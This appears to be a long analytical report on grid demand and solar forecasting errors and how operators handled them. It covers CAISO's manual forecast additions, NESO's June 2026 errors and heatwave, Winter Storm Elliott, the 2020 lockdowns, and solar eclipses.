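On 20 July the average addition between 4 and 9 p.m. was 710 MW. The hour-ahead market had scheduled more than 8,000 MW of exports for 7 to 8 p.m., when supply and demand changed quickly. Hildebrandt found that California still had enough capacity for its own demand and reserves in every hour, but barely enough to deliver the exports as well. CAISO declared a level 1 energy emergency alert, the lowest of three levels. Dispatchers had sharply raised their additions by the next day and kept them high for the rest of the year.

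A larger addition would probably have prevented the alert by reducing the exports that the market accepted. This is good evidence that additions can help, but weaker evidence that they need to be large every evening, since dispatchers had managed with small ones for most of the two months. To decide whether the trial was a failure, CAISO would need to weigh the one alert against the money saved on all the other evenings, and Hildebrandt gives no figure for the saving. CAISO would also need to consider the effect on neighbours, because a larger addition protects California partly by refusing them power.

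### Capacity added after the day-ahead market

CAISO's staff can also raise the forecast in residual unit commitment, the step that schedules extra plant after the day-ahead market. As the previous section described, they use a regression to size the addition and choose the percentile of forecast errors to cover. These additions are easier to assess than the real-time ones because they have a stated target. In 2025 staff made none on 52% of days. The monitor's results for the rest are:

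| Percentile targeted | Hours covered | Days | Average addition (MW) | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | Morning and evening peaks | 48 | 1,538 | 81% |
| 50th | About 16 hours | 71 | 1,052 | 79% |
| 75th | About 16 hours | 41 | 1,558 | 89% |
| 97.5th | About 16 hours | 15 | 2,732 | 98% |

When staff aimed to cover half of the errors, they covered about four-fifths, mainly because the regression predicts the worst quarter-hour in each hour, while the monitor scores all four. Across 2025 the median error was about −150 MW, so net demand was usually slightly below the day-ahead forecast. In the monitor's reconstruction, the 50th-percentile addition averaged about 700 MW, roughly 850 MW more than needed to cover half of the errors.

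This extra margin makes a shortage less likely, but staff who choose "50%" get much more protection than the label suggests. The monitor couldn't get data on which percentile staff had chosen each day, so it estimated the percentile from the size of the addition. The year's largest error in the direction that causes a shortage was 6,500 MW, more than twice the average addition on the most cautious days.

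The average addition fell from 656 MW in 2024 to 370 MW in 2025. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2025) describes a "controlled reduction" in these additions and more moderate hour-ahead adjustments, and attributes both to better processes. The weather also helped, as demand peaked at 44,434 MW in summer 2025, compared with about 52,000 MW in 2022, and CAISO had spare capacity.

Payments to power stations that couldn't recover their costs after residual unit commitment rose by 72% in 2025, to $47.4 million, even though the additions were smaller. The total capacity required in that step had increased, mainly because financial traders sold more power in the day-ahead market without having plants to generate it, and CAISO has to replace those sales with real capacity.

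The stronger evidence that CAISO can operate with fewer manual additions comes from 2026. On 1 May it began buying imbalance reserves, which cover much of the same uncertainty. Staff then made no day-ahead additions in May and made them on only two days in June. In July the additions averaged 125 MW, down from 835 MW a year earlier, according to Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026). CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) reports 139 hours with an addition that month, compared with 452 in July 2025. Demand peaked at 43,625 MW in July 2026 and at only about 40,000 MW in July 2025, so mild weather can't explain the fall.

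CAISO still pays for caution. Imbalance reserves cost about $10.6 million from May to July across the three areas that now share the day-ahead market. CAISO also bought slightly more upward capacity through residual unit commitment than in the same months of 2025. Much of the protection that staff used to add by hand now has a published requirement and a price, so outsiders can debate whether it is worth the money. The reserves do not replace the real-time evening adjustments.

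### Does human judgement improve a forecast?

The best large study of this question, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In each company, planners could change the forecasts that software produced. Their changes improved average accuracy in three of the four.

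Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners probably made large changes when they had information the software lacked, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they were only tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to optimism.

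The evidence on sales forecasts is a weak guide to California's evening additions, whose large size would count in their favor and whose upward direction would count against them. A sales planner who raises a forecast is usually trying to predict sales, while a dispatcher may add 1,400 MW without expecting demand to rise at all. The evidence applies better to corrections for a specific event. A dispatcher who knows that a power station has just failed has information the model lacks, like a planner who knows about a promotion, but one who adds 50 MW because the forecast feels low probably has no such information.

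### Trust and blame

Laboratory experiments suggest that people forgive a computer's mistakes less readily than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly.

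If dispatchers behave the same way, one memorable miss could outweigh months of good forecasts, and being able to override a forecast might make them more willing to rely on it. CAISO's sudden return to large additions after 20 July 2023 looks like the first effect, but it could equally have been a reasonable response to new evidence about the risk. The participants in the experiments weren't dispatchers, and their choices couldn't cause a power outage.

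A visible record of a forecast's past performance should help dispatchers, because they can compare one bad afternoon with a few hundred ordinary ones. Access to someone who can explain the forecast should also help. British engineers wanted reasons before they would work with a model's reserve recommendations, as the previous section described, and an operational forecaster can give reasons that a chart can't, such as a front arriving late. The evidence for both kinds of help comes mostly from developers and system operators describing their own projects, and it doesn't include measurements of how often dispatchers followed a forecast before and after they had such help.

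The risk of blame probably matters at least as much. A dispatcher who adds 1,000 MW too much slightly raises costs for millions of customers, few of whom will ever hear about it, but one who adds 1,000 MW too little may have to explain an emergency alert. According to CAISO's manual, dispatchers don't consider whether their adjustments affect prices. This keeps commercial pressure out of the control room, but it also gives dispatchers little reason to choose a smaller adjustment, so even one who fully trusted the forecast would tend to add something.

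## What went wrong with Britain's forecasts in June 2026?

NESO's day-ahead forecasts of National Demand were off by an average of 922 MW in June 2026, compared with a five-year June average of 546 MW. Britain also had a record heatwave that month, and on the evening of the 23rd the grid's frequency fell several times below 49.8 Hz, the bottom of NESO's normal operating range. Heat explains only part of the poor forecasting, since the largest error was on a cool day two weeks earlier. Whether forecast errors caused the low frequency is still in dispute.

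### Large errors before the heat arrived

The figures below come from NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) and *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). For demand, NESO compares the first official measurement for each half-hour with the forecast it published between 9 and 10 a.m. the day before.

| Month in 2026 | Demand error (MW) | Same month in 2025 (MW) | Five-year average (MW) | Wind error | Five-year average for wind |
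|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 754 | 671 | 732 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| May | 735 | 692 | 630 | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| June | 922 | 616 | 546 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| July | 813 | 584 | 525 | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Demand forecasts were less accurate in March than in June. NESO reported an average demand error of 985 MW for March, before any summer heat. Watt-Logic, a British blog about the electricity industry, calculates that the average error rose from around 600 MW in the early 2020s to 800 MW in the first half of 2026. June stands out because demand is usually easier to forecast in summer. The error was 69% above the five-year average in June and 55% above it in July.

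The largest forecast error in June was 4.6 GW, between 4 and 4:30 p.m. on the 8th. The first two weeks of the month were cloudy, wet and sometimes windy, with daytime temperatures mostly in the high teens. Solar generation is the most likely cause, because little else can change National Demand by several gigawatts on a mild afternoon. By Watt-Logic's figures, the largest error as a share of demand was 27%, on 13 June. Both errors came before the worst of the heat.

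A few very bad days don't explain the monthly average either. NESO lists the three worst days as 11 June (1,401 MW), 27 June (1,601 MW) and 28 June (1,324 MW), and the other 27 days still averaged about 864 MW. That assumes NESO's list is right, which is in some doubt because the July report gives the same three figures for three different dates. Someone probably copied June's numbers into July's table.

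Wind forecasts were more accurate than usual. NESO measures their error as a share of the capacity of large metered wind farms, excluding farms that it told to change their output or that withdrew from the market. National Demand doesn't subtract the output of large metered wind farms, so forecasting it well doesn't reduce the demand error. June's wind score is more impressive than July's because June had some windy spells, while high pressure kept July's wind low, steady and fairly easy to forecast.

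### What NESO blamed

From mid-June, heat built up over England and Wales. The Met Office issued red warnings for extreme heat three days in a row, and the temperature reached 37.7°C, a record for June. This heatwave was the second of five by mid-September, according to *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026).

NESO described "existing tools and AI/ML models struggling to transition" to changing or extraordinary conditions. It called solar forecasting the major obstacle and thought extreme temperatures had affected solar panels' performance. It blamed the errors of 27 and 28 June on changes in people's behaviour as well as solar forecasts.

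Heat can cause errors in forecasts of both solar output and electricity use. A typical solar panel loses about 0.4% of its output for each degree it warms. If Britain's panels run 10°C hotter than a model assumes, a solar forecast of 14 GW will be about 0.6 GW too high. If fans and air conditioners also use 0.5 GW more than expected, the two errors together will put National Demand about 1.1 GW above forecast.

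But hot panels can't explain 8 June, or the solar errors that NESO blamed for 11 June. Changing weather fits those days better. NESO says its new solar models perform well under clear or overcast skies but need better weather data and further work to cope with changing conditions. On a day of broken cloud, solar output depends on how much cloud there is and when it passes, and day-ahead weather forecasts often get these wrong.

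Other possible causes had small effects. The football World Cup made little difference to June's average error, although England's matches produced some large surges in demand when viewers switched on their kettles. On 23 days, NESO also paid customers to use less electricity through its Demand Flexibility Service. These reductions totalled 2,253 MWh, or about 3 MW averaged over the month.

### Old software and delayed replacements

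NESO was also moving its IT services to its own computing environment, which caused what it called "significant and prolonged IT issues". In July its older forecasting tools had many faults, largely because of the move. NESO listed IT problems among the causes of large forecast errors on 5 and 22 July. One demand forecast and four wind forecasts that month came out late or not at all.

NESO reported no such faults in June, when every demand forecast came out on time. The IT move therefore probably does not explain why June's forecasts were so poor, although an old tool can produce forecasts that are on time but inaccurate.

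The move did have an indirect effect by delaying the replacement of NESO's demand models with ones that will use machine learning and more recent weather data. Upgrades that Microsoft required also took up staff time. In both reports, NESO expected to bring the new models into service in "Q3 2026". That would mean October to December if NESO was using its financial year, as it does when it calls April to June Q1.

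The delay's effect on the forecasts is hard to estimate. Better weather data might have reduced the errors on days of broken cloud. But a new model would have been trained on no more examples of a 37.7°C June than the old one, and learned models are often unreliable outside the range of their training data.

### Which causes can outsiders tell apart?

The growth of solar power is the easiest to estimate. Embedded solar output peaked at 14.0 GW in July 2025 and 15.8 GW in July 2026, an increase of 13%. If the whole demand error had grown in the same proportion, it would have risen from 616 MW in June 2025 to about 695 MW in June 2026. Solar growth would then account for about a quarter of the actual increase in the error. By the same calculation, it would account for about a third of the increase in July.

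This is a rough estimate, since errors may not grow in step with solar output, and peak output depends on the weather as well as the number of panels. Growth in solar capacity could also have added more to the errors than the calculation allows if NESO's capacity figures were out of date. Even so, most of the increase in errors since the previous summer probably has another cause.

The weather forecasts are harder to judge. NESO's wind forecasts did well, so its weather data can't have been bad in every respect, but its cloud forecasts could still have been poor. NESO could separate errors in the weather forecasts from errors in its solar model by rerunning the model with measured weather, but its monthly reports give no such breakdown.

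For the same reason, nobody outside NESO can quantify how much machine learning contributed. NESO grouped its learned models with its "existing tools", so the older methods evidently struggled too. It didn't say which learned models it meant, but they can't have been the new national demand models, which weren't in service yet. NESO also didn't say whether Quartz Solar, which beat its older solar forecast in earlier comparisons, did better than that forecast in the heat. June is therefore poor evidence for or against learned forecasts in general.

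Anyone with the half-hourly data could compare night-time and daytime errors to check whether the demand model was at fault as well as the solar forecasts. Solar forecasts can't cause errors in the middle of the night, so night-time errors must come mainly from misjudging how much electricity people used or how much small wind farms on local networks generated. NESO says the heat raised demand most noticeably overnight. If night-time errors were also much larger than usual, the demand model must have been partly at fault. If only the daytime errors grew, NESO would be right to concentrate on its solar forecasts.

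### The evening of 23 June

On Tuesday 23 June, demand was above the day-ahead forecast from 8 a.m., and by late afternoon the gap was more than 1,500 MW, according to Watt-Logic's comparison of the published figures. Young reports that wholesale electricity prices rose above £500 per megawatt-hour that day. It was not among the three days with the largest average errors.

Frequency then fell below 49.8 Hz several times between 6:30 and 8:30 p.m. Since 20 May, NESO had been limited to trading 1,500 MW across all its interconnectors in any half-hour, and it reached that limit at the start of the evening. It then used emergency measures to reduce exports, first to the Netherlands and then to France. Watt-Logic credits these cuts with steadying the frequency.

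No customers lost power. The lowest frequency that week was 49.66 Hz, according to *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. Dyke points out that the legal limits are 49.5 and 50.5 Hz and that 49.8 Hz is an internal guideline for routine conditions. But a system that stays below its normal range for long periods has less room to absorb the sudden loss of a power station.

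#### The case against the demand forecast

Watt-Logic argues that the demand forecast was probably the key factor. The day-ahead forecast for 23 June was too low for most of the day, and at its worst the error exceeded 1,400 MW, the largest single loss of supply that NESO must hold reserve against. NESO issued its first ever summer Electricity Margin Notices, which ask the market for more capacity, for 24 and 26 June, but it issued none for the evening of the 23rd. Watt-Logic takes this as a sign that NESO "simply didn't see the problem coming".

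The comparison with 1,400 MW is imperfect because NESO holds further reserve for forecast errors. In the Smith Institute's tests of NESO's reserve model, the recommended total averaged about 3,500 MW. The control room also has hours to respond to an error that builds up from 8 a.m., whereas a power station can fail instantly.

Watt-Logic concedes that the error was smaller in the evening, when frequency was low, but notes that half-hourly averages can hide larger errors from minute to minute. However, minute-to-minute variation would not normally keep frequency low on and off for two hours if dispatchers had spare generating capacity.

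The published figures also don't show what dispatchers knew. NESO updates its demand forecast during the day but doesn't publish the updates, as Watt-Logic acknowledges. By 6:30 p.m., demand had been above the day-ahead forecast for more than ten hours and staff could see this, so the latest update may have been close to correct. In that case, dispatchers knew they would be short of power and couldn't find enough. If the updates were also too low, the shortage surprised them. Better forecasting on the day would help only in the second case.

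The day-ahead error could have done harm even if later forecasts corrected it. Traders and power station owners use NESO's published forecast to plan. If it is 1,500 MW too low, they may leave a slow-starting power station off or sell too much power abroad, and by the time the forecast improves it may be too late to reverse those decisions. This is the most plausible way for the forecast to have contributed, but showing that it happened would require records of what companies planned and when.

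#### NESO's account

Dyke attributes that week's difficulties to low wind, reduced availability of gas-fired power stations, sustained high demand, unfavourable interconnector flows and network constraints, but does not list forecast error as a cause.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Suppose, using imaginary numbers, that at 7 p.m. demand was 800 MW above the day-ahead forecast, gas-fired stations could supply 1,000 MW less than planned, and exports were 1,000 MW higher than planned. NESO would then need an extra 2,800 MW. With 2,000 MW of reserve, it would be 800 MW short. Removing any one of the three problems would close the gap, so each could fairly be called decisive. An investigation would need to establish the real numbers.

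Network constraints may also have mattered, because spare power only helps if the lines can carry it to where people need it. Watt-Logic raised the possibility that NESO couldn't call on more generation without breaking its own network limits. *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026) later reported that leaked NESO papers recorded five breaches of such limits during the incident. Dyke had written that no lines or cables were overloaded. Both statements can be true, because some limits exist to keep the system safe after a possible fault, and NESO can exceed them without overloading anything at the time. A better demand forecast would not have added network capacity, but it might have given staff more time to plan around the constraints.

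### What the investigations have found

Two investigations followed. The first was into whistleblowers' allegations, which the Conservative MP Claire Coutinho took to Parliament in July. Ofgem's *Review of energy system operation during extreme heat* lists the main concerns as poor record-keeping, possible hiding of data about risks to the system, and improper influence on decisions. On 9 July, NESO asked the law firm Eversheds Sutherland to investigate.

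Eversheds interviewed 36 witnesses and published its report on 19 October. It found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, according to EconoTimes' *Britain's Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026). But it raised concerns about culture and governance, and some witnesses said senior leaders didn't clearly understand the control room's work. The allegations were not about forecasting, and Eversheds's remit did not cover whether the grid had met its security standards.

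NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, has since resigned. Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) links this to scrutiny of NESO's culture, governance and operational decisions during the heat, not to its forecasting record.

The second investigation does cover forecasting. On 17 July Ofgem ordered NESO to review the events of the week, under the terms in Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026). NESO must compare its forecast errors in the critical periods with its average errors, both overall and in similar conditions. It must also say whether its forecasts allowed for the extreme heat, and how their accuracy and timing may have affected the market.

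The terms also require NESO to show how its plans changed from the day before to real time, when it became clear how serious the problem was, and how much each cause mattered. This could fill the gap in the public record. The reviewers work for NESO, which is a drawback, but they are separate from its other staff, report to non-executive directors, and are overseen by a group chaired by Ofgem.

The review had not published any conclusions about the forecasts as of early December. NESO is due to send Ofgem its final report by 11 December, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on the security of the grid by 31 January 2027. According to EconoTimes, Ofgem has so far identified extreme heat, higher demand, reduced generation and changing interconnector flows as contributing factors, without saying how much each contributed. Higher demand does not show whether the forecasts were wrong, because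 high demand can be forecast correctly.

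## What happened on other unusual days?

System operators have handled solar eclipses well, although an eclipse can remove gigawatts of solar power within an hour. Astronomers can calculate eclipses exactly. Operators did much worse in the American winter storm of December 2022, when most demand forecasts were far too low even though weather forecasters had warned of severe cold nine days ahead. The demand models had few similar days in their training data.

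### Demand in Winter Storm Elliott

On 14 December 2022 the US National Weather Service warned of a high risk of extreme cold across most of the country east of the Rockies from the 22nd to the 25th. The storm, known as Elliott, hit the eastern grid hardest on Friday 23 and Saturday 24 December. The official investigation is FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). (NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids.) For eight system operators and utilities in the worst-hit area, the inquiry compares peak demand on those two days with the forecasts made one, two, three and four days ahead.

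Of those 64 forecasts, only eight were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many of these organisations normally aim for 3% or less. The forecasts generally improved as each day approached, but most were still too low.

The 64 errors were closer to one large error shared by many forecasters than to independent mistakes. Four forecasts of the same peak share most of their data, and the same mass of cold air covered all eight areas.

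One of the eight was PJM, the system operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Several operators elsewhere had similar trouble. In the table below, PJM's figures come from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), and the rest come from S&P Global (2023). MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States, and ISO-NE runs the grid in New England.

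| System operator | Day | Forecast peak (GW) | Actual peak (GW) | Forecast too low by | How it made the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 23 December | 127.0 | 136.0 | 6.6% | Several trained models, adjusted by staff |
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67.8 | 73.7 | 8% | Backup software with one weather supplier |
| ERCOT | 23 December | About 71 | 73.9 | 4% | Backup software with one weather supplier |
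| MISO | 23 December | 100.0 | 105.9 | 5.5% | Model trained on past demand |
| Southwest Power Pool | Storm peaks | Not given | 47.2 at the highest | 9% | Commercial and in-house systems |
| ISO-NE | 24 December | Not given | Not given | Almost nothing | Modelling software |

ISO-NE thought it had done better partly because New England uses less electric heating and had less unusual temperatures, so its software had more similar days to draw on. It had more difficulty outside the peak hours, when Arctic air moved further east than weather forecasters predicted.

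These accounts don't distinguish neural networks from simpler regressions, so the storm is evidence about models fitted to past demand in general, not about any one kind of machine learning.

### Why the models were too low

Part of the error came from the weather forecasts. ERCOT's head of system operations said the cold arrived "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had predicted. But when some of the organisations that FERC and NERC studied reran their demand models with the measured temperatures, the results were still wrong, so the models' estimates of how weather affects demand were also inaccurate.

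Most of the eight had only three years of past demand in their models. For one of them, temperatures were three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and it had no demand data for such cold. The date made forecasting harder because the models had learned that demand falls on holidays, but their data included few holiday weekends and hardly any cold ones. This time, the cold raised demand more than the holiday lowered it.

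Electric heating makes demand rise faster as the temperature drops. A heat pump becomes less effective in severe cold, so it switches on an ordinary electric heater as well. FERC and NERC report that hourly electricity demand in homes with heat pumps can be up to four times as high at −23°C as at 0°C.

A fast drop in temperature also makes heaters run all at once instead of cycling on and off at different times. Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 10-kilowatt heater that normally runs half the time. At any moment about half of the heaters are on, and they use 500 MW. If the cold forces every heater to run constantly, they use 1,000 MW. Data from milder days would include only the first part of this rise, so a model trained on that data would have to extrapolate, which many learned models do badly.

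PJM's peak of 136,010 MW was close to the 136,867 MW that PJM had expected for an ordinary winter, and it was not among PJM's ten highest winter peaks. PJM's record, 143,225 MW, dates from February 2015, but its models train on three years of data, so their training data did not include that day. Data from more years would have included more severe cold, but also years with fewer rooftop panels and data centres, when the same temperature produced a different demand.

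PJM already followed much of the usual advice on forecasting. It received weather forecasts from three suppliers for 28 weather stations, ran several demand models, weighted them by performance and updated the results every hour. Using several suppliers and models protects against the failure of any one of them, but it can't supply an example that is missing from all the training data.

### Staff corrections during the storm

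PJM's staff knew that 23 December would be unusual. The day before, forecasters and dispatchers together raised the expected peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. The original forecast turned out to be 11,410 MW too low, so the increase removed only about a fifth of the error.

Their next correction was less successful. On the morning of the 23rd, demand was below the forecast. The team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would keep doing so on the 24th. But the cold front was still moving into PJM's area, and demand then climbed all day instead of dipping after the morning peak. The low morning demand probably had more to do with the timing of the front than with the holiday.

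Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance reports that at 5:45 a.m. on 23 December, PJM forecast an 8 a.m. peak of 119,745 MW for the next day. The forecast was 8.62% too low, an error of more than 10 GW.

Santee Cooper and the jointly owned Kentucky utilities LG&E/KU used a cruder method. They added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and had the lowest average errors of the eight utilities for 24 December. Adding a margin will improve any forecast that turns out to be too low, so two cases from one storm don't show that it is a good habit. They do suggest that staff who can't estimate an error precisely may still know whether the forecast is likely to be too high or too low.

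ERCOT's problem was which forecast to use. On 6 December it had upgraded its main forecasting system, made by Itron. An ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that the upgraded system counted the effect of holidays twice, which made its forecasts too low. Itron denied that its software was at fault. It said it understood that ERCOT hadn't had time to test the new features thoroughly and had used other forecasts during the storm.

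The backup, from General Electric, could use only one supplier's weather forecast. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, later said that the backup's errors were larger than Itron's would have been. If ERCOT had already stopped using Itron's forecast, the double counting didn't cause the storm errors directly, but it led staff to rely on a weaker forecast. Setting aside a forecast with a known fault was still reasonable, but ERCOT had timed the major upgrade poorly by introducing it at the start of winter with a weaker backup.

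### How much did the forecasts matter?

ERCOT and PJM kept supplying their customers through the storm. Six utilities in the south-east could not, and ordered these power cuts:

| Utility | Power cut off (MW) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | About 1,500 | 23 December, 10:31 a.m. to 12:43 p.m. |
| TVA | Up to about 3,200 | 24 December, 5:51 to 11:30 a.m. |
| LG&E/KU | Over 300 | 23 December, 5:58 to 10:11 p.m. |
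| Duke Energy Carolinas | 1,000 | 24 December, 6:27 a.m. to 3:45 p.m. |
| Duke Energy Progress | 961 | 24 December, 6:25 to 8:43 a.m. |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | 95 | 24 December, 8:00 to 8:09 a.m. |
| Santee Cooper | 86 | 24 December, 7:18 to 7:33 a.m. |

These were the largest controlled power cuts in the history of the eastern grid, and the first TVA had ever ordered. The table includes both utilities that had added a margin to their forecasts.

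The main cause was power station failures. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service across the eastern United States. Equipment froze, machinery broke and gas supplies ran short. More than three-quarters of the generating units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above their documented minimum operating temperatures.

According to its own figures, PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity for an expected peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of 31,000 MW. Demand was 9,000 MW higher than expected. Power-station outages grew by 19,600 MW between about 5 a.m. and 6 p.m., using up roughly twice as much of the margin as the extra demand did.

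PJM's dispatchers cut exports, called on reserves five times in two days, borrowed reserve from the north-east and told some stations to run above their normal maximum. They also paid large customers to use less. PJM first estimated that this had reduced demand by 7,400 MW, but later found it was about 3,500 MW. On the 24th it asked the public to save electricity and warned network companies that it might have to order power cuts.

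A better demand forecast could still have helped, because some power stations need long notice. On the evening of the 23rd, PJM considered about 3,000 MW of slow-starting stations, but it was too late to start them. Another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance, and PJM could recall it only with 72 hours' notice. Together these stations could have covered about half of the demand error, if they had worked.

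The low forecasts may also have left some gas-fired stations without fuel. FERC and NERC found that many stations had not arranged fuel before their operators called on them, and by then they couldn't get any. A higher forecast might have led operators to schedule those stations earlier, while gas was still available. TVA (2023) explains that its ten-day forecast influences what it buys in the day-ahead market and which stations it runs, so an error in that forecast can affect decisions well before a storm arrives.

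Neither report calculates how many power cuts a perfect demand forecast would have prevented. Such a forecast would probably have reduced the cuts but not eliminated them, because so many stations were failing.

PJM recommended an independent review of its extreme-weather forecasting, and in May 2023 it raised its reserve requirement. FERC and NERC advised operators to prepare several days ahead for a wider range of demand, power-station failures, fuel shortages and trouble in neighbouring areas.

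### Demand during the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns changed demand without any unusual weather. California's stay-at-home order took effect on 20 March 2020. In a presentation that June, CAISO estimated the effect using a backcast. It reran its demand model with the actual weather and compared the result with measured demand. The model had been trained on demand from normal times, so the difference was mostly due to the lockdown.

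From 23 March to 7 June, demand was on average 3.7% lower than the model predicted on weekdays and 1.4% lower at weekends. The average weekday reduction ranged from 0.5% to 12% depending on the hour, and was largest between about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. If the model predicted 25,000 MW, a 12% reduction would be 3,000 MW.

The pattern of demand over the day changed as well as the total, with a different morning rise and a shift in the peak. Subtracting 3.7% from every forecast would therefore have made the forecasts too low in the evening and too high during the working day. The effect also depended on the weather. In the first heatwave of the period, from 4 to 10 May, evening peak demand was almost the same as the model had forecast, presumably because people at home still used their air conditioners.

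CAISO acknowledged that its models could not have anticipated the order. Its staff adjusted them, and the day-ahead forecast was already better than the unadjusted version in March. The improvements, apparently in percentage points of error, were:

| Forecast | April 2020 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | 2.17 | 2.82 |
| A few hours ahead | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Hour-ahead | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 15-minute market | 0.26 | 0.22 |
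| 5-minute market | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The adjustment mattered much less for short-range forecasts, probably because they start from recent demand. If people are using 10% less electricity than usual at noon, a forecast for 12:05 already includes most of the drop. A day-ahead model doesn't have such recent readings for the hours it forecasts, so it predicts normal demand for that day of the week until someone corrects it or its training data include the change.

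By late May, weather was again causing some of the largest errors. CAISO forecast a high peak for 28 May after several hot days, but the coast was more than 5°F (about 3°C) cooler than expected. This suggests that the adjusted model had accounted for much of the lockdown's effect within about two months. It doesn't show how quickly an automatic model would have become accurate again, because people kept adjusting this one.

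CAISO reported no effect on grid reliability. Its forecast was too high, which helped because an operator that expects too much demand has spare power stations. A forecast that was too low by the same percentage, on a day when supplies were short, could have been dangerous.

### Cloud over Alice Springs and smoke over California

Alice Springs, in central Australia, lost all power at 2:18 p.m. on Sunday 13 October 2019, a hot, humid day. About 12,000 customers had no electricity for half an hour to ten hours. According to the Australian Energy Council's *Is there a cloud over NT’s energy transition?*, early news reports focused on a passing cloud that had cut the output of rooftop panels and the 4 MW Uterne solar farm.

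The cloud started the sequence, and the system's operators had not foreseen it, but the official investigators did not treat it as a root cause. The Northern Territory's Utilities Commission agreed with its consultant, Entura, that a power system should be able to cope with such a drop, according to a passage quoted by ECNT, a local environmental group. The Northern Territory Government summed up the findings as a mixture of equipment failure and human error.

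Alice Springs is therefore a weak example of a forecasting failure. None of these accounts mentions a machine-learning forecast, so there is no reason to blame one. A few minutes' warning could have let dispatchers start another generator, but it wouldn't have fixed equipment that failed when they needed it.

The system's small size made the cloud more dangerous. One cloud can cover most of a single town's panels within minutes, whereas a cloud over one British city leaves most of the country's panels unaffected. The operator of a small system therefore needs either a very local nowcast or enough fast reserve to cover the loss of most of its solar output without warning. The government accepted 14 of the investigation's 15 recommendations in full and the other in principle. The Utilities Commission was still reporting on their progress in its *August 2024 Progress Report* (2024).

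Wildfire smoke reduces solar output more slowly, but over a much larger area. The US Energy Information Administration reported that average solar generation in CAISO's area in the first two weeks of September 2020, when fires were burning across California, was nearly 30% below the July average. Smoke didn't cause all of the drop, because September days are shorter and the sun is lower. The comparison is also with July output rather than a forecast, so it doesn't show how well CAISO predicted the drop.

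A solar forecast based on a weather model that leaves out smoke will be too high on smoky days. Live correction can remove much of the error from forecasts for the next few hours, because the smoke will probably still be there. A day-ahead forecast needs a prediction of where the smoke will go, which depends on the wind and on how the fires burn.

### Eclipses

For an eclipse, a forecaster can start with the ordinary solar forecast and multiply it by the share of the Sun that remains uncovered:

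eclipse forecast = ordinary forecast × (1 − share of the Sun covered)

If panels would normally produce 10 GW and the Moon covers 80% of the Sun, the forecast is about 2 GW. This is approximate because the Sun's edge is slightly dimmer than its centre. Repeating the calculation for each place and minute gives the full fall and recovery in output. The calculation uses ordinary physics and requires no training data.

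Building the eclipse into the forecast from the start prevents two mistakes that a learned model could otherwise make. PVNet, for example, takes the Sun's position as an input but not the Moon's, so it would forecast a normal afternoon unless its weather data included the eclipse. Live correction could then make the forecast for the recovery worse. In the example, output at the deepest point is 8 GW below the ordinary forecast, so a correction with a weight of 0.5 for the next hour would lower that hour's forecast from 10 to 6 GW, just as the Sun was coming back.

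A solar eclipse on the morning of 20 March 2015 was Europe's first large test. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, had warned that about 35 GW of solar power could fade and return within two hours if skies were clear. German operators bought extra reserve, and Italy's operator switched off some large solar plants in advance to keep them from adding to the swing. The eclipse caused no power cuts.

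On 8 April 2024 a total eclipse crossed the United States from Texas to New England in the early afternoon, when solar output is normally high. ERCOT worked with its solar forecast vendors beforehand to include the eclipse in their models. No system operator had to cut off customers.

A total solar eclipse crossed Spain on 12 August 2026. Agencia SINC's *La otra sombra del eclipse* put the expected loss of solar power at up to 9.7 GW across Europe, including 5 GW in Spain. The eclipse was easier to manage because it came close to sunset, when solar output is already falling. But drought had reduced what nuclear and hydroelectric stations could supply, so operators jointly arranged extra reserves.

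Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, expected the solar eclipse to have a limited, temporary effect and expected no difficulty meeting demand, according to Fernández (2026) in *¿Puede el eclipse solar provocar problemas en la red eléctrica española?*. Casas Aparicio (2026), in *¿Cómo afecta el eclipse al sistema eléctrico?*, described running the system that day as "relatively simple" because everyone knew the eclipse was coming. These accounts date from before the eclipse or the morning of it, so they are evidence of how operators prepared, not of how accurate their forecasts were.

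Even an eclipse forecast has some uncertainty, because cloud cover is harder to predict than the Moon's position and there is less solar power to lose on an overcast day. This uncertainty is fairly easy to plan for. Output can't fall below zero, so an operator that prepares for a clear sky has prepared for nearly the largest possible loss.

### Why the eclipses were easier

PJM's demand error on 23 December 2022 was 9.0 GW, almost as large as the solar loss that operators expected across all of Europe in August 2026. Unlike PJM, the European operators had their estimate in advance and could arrange replacement power for a known hour.

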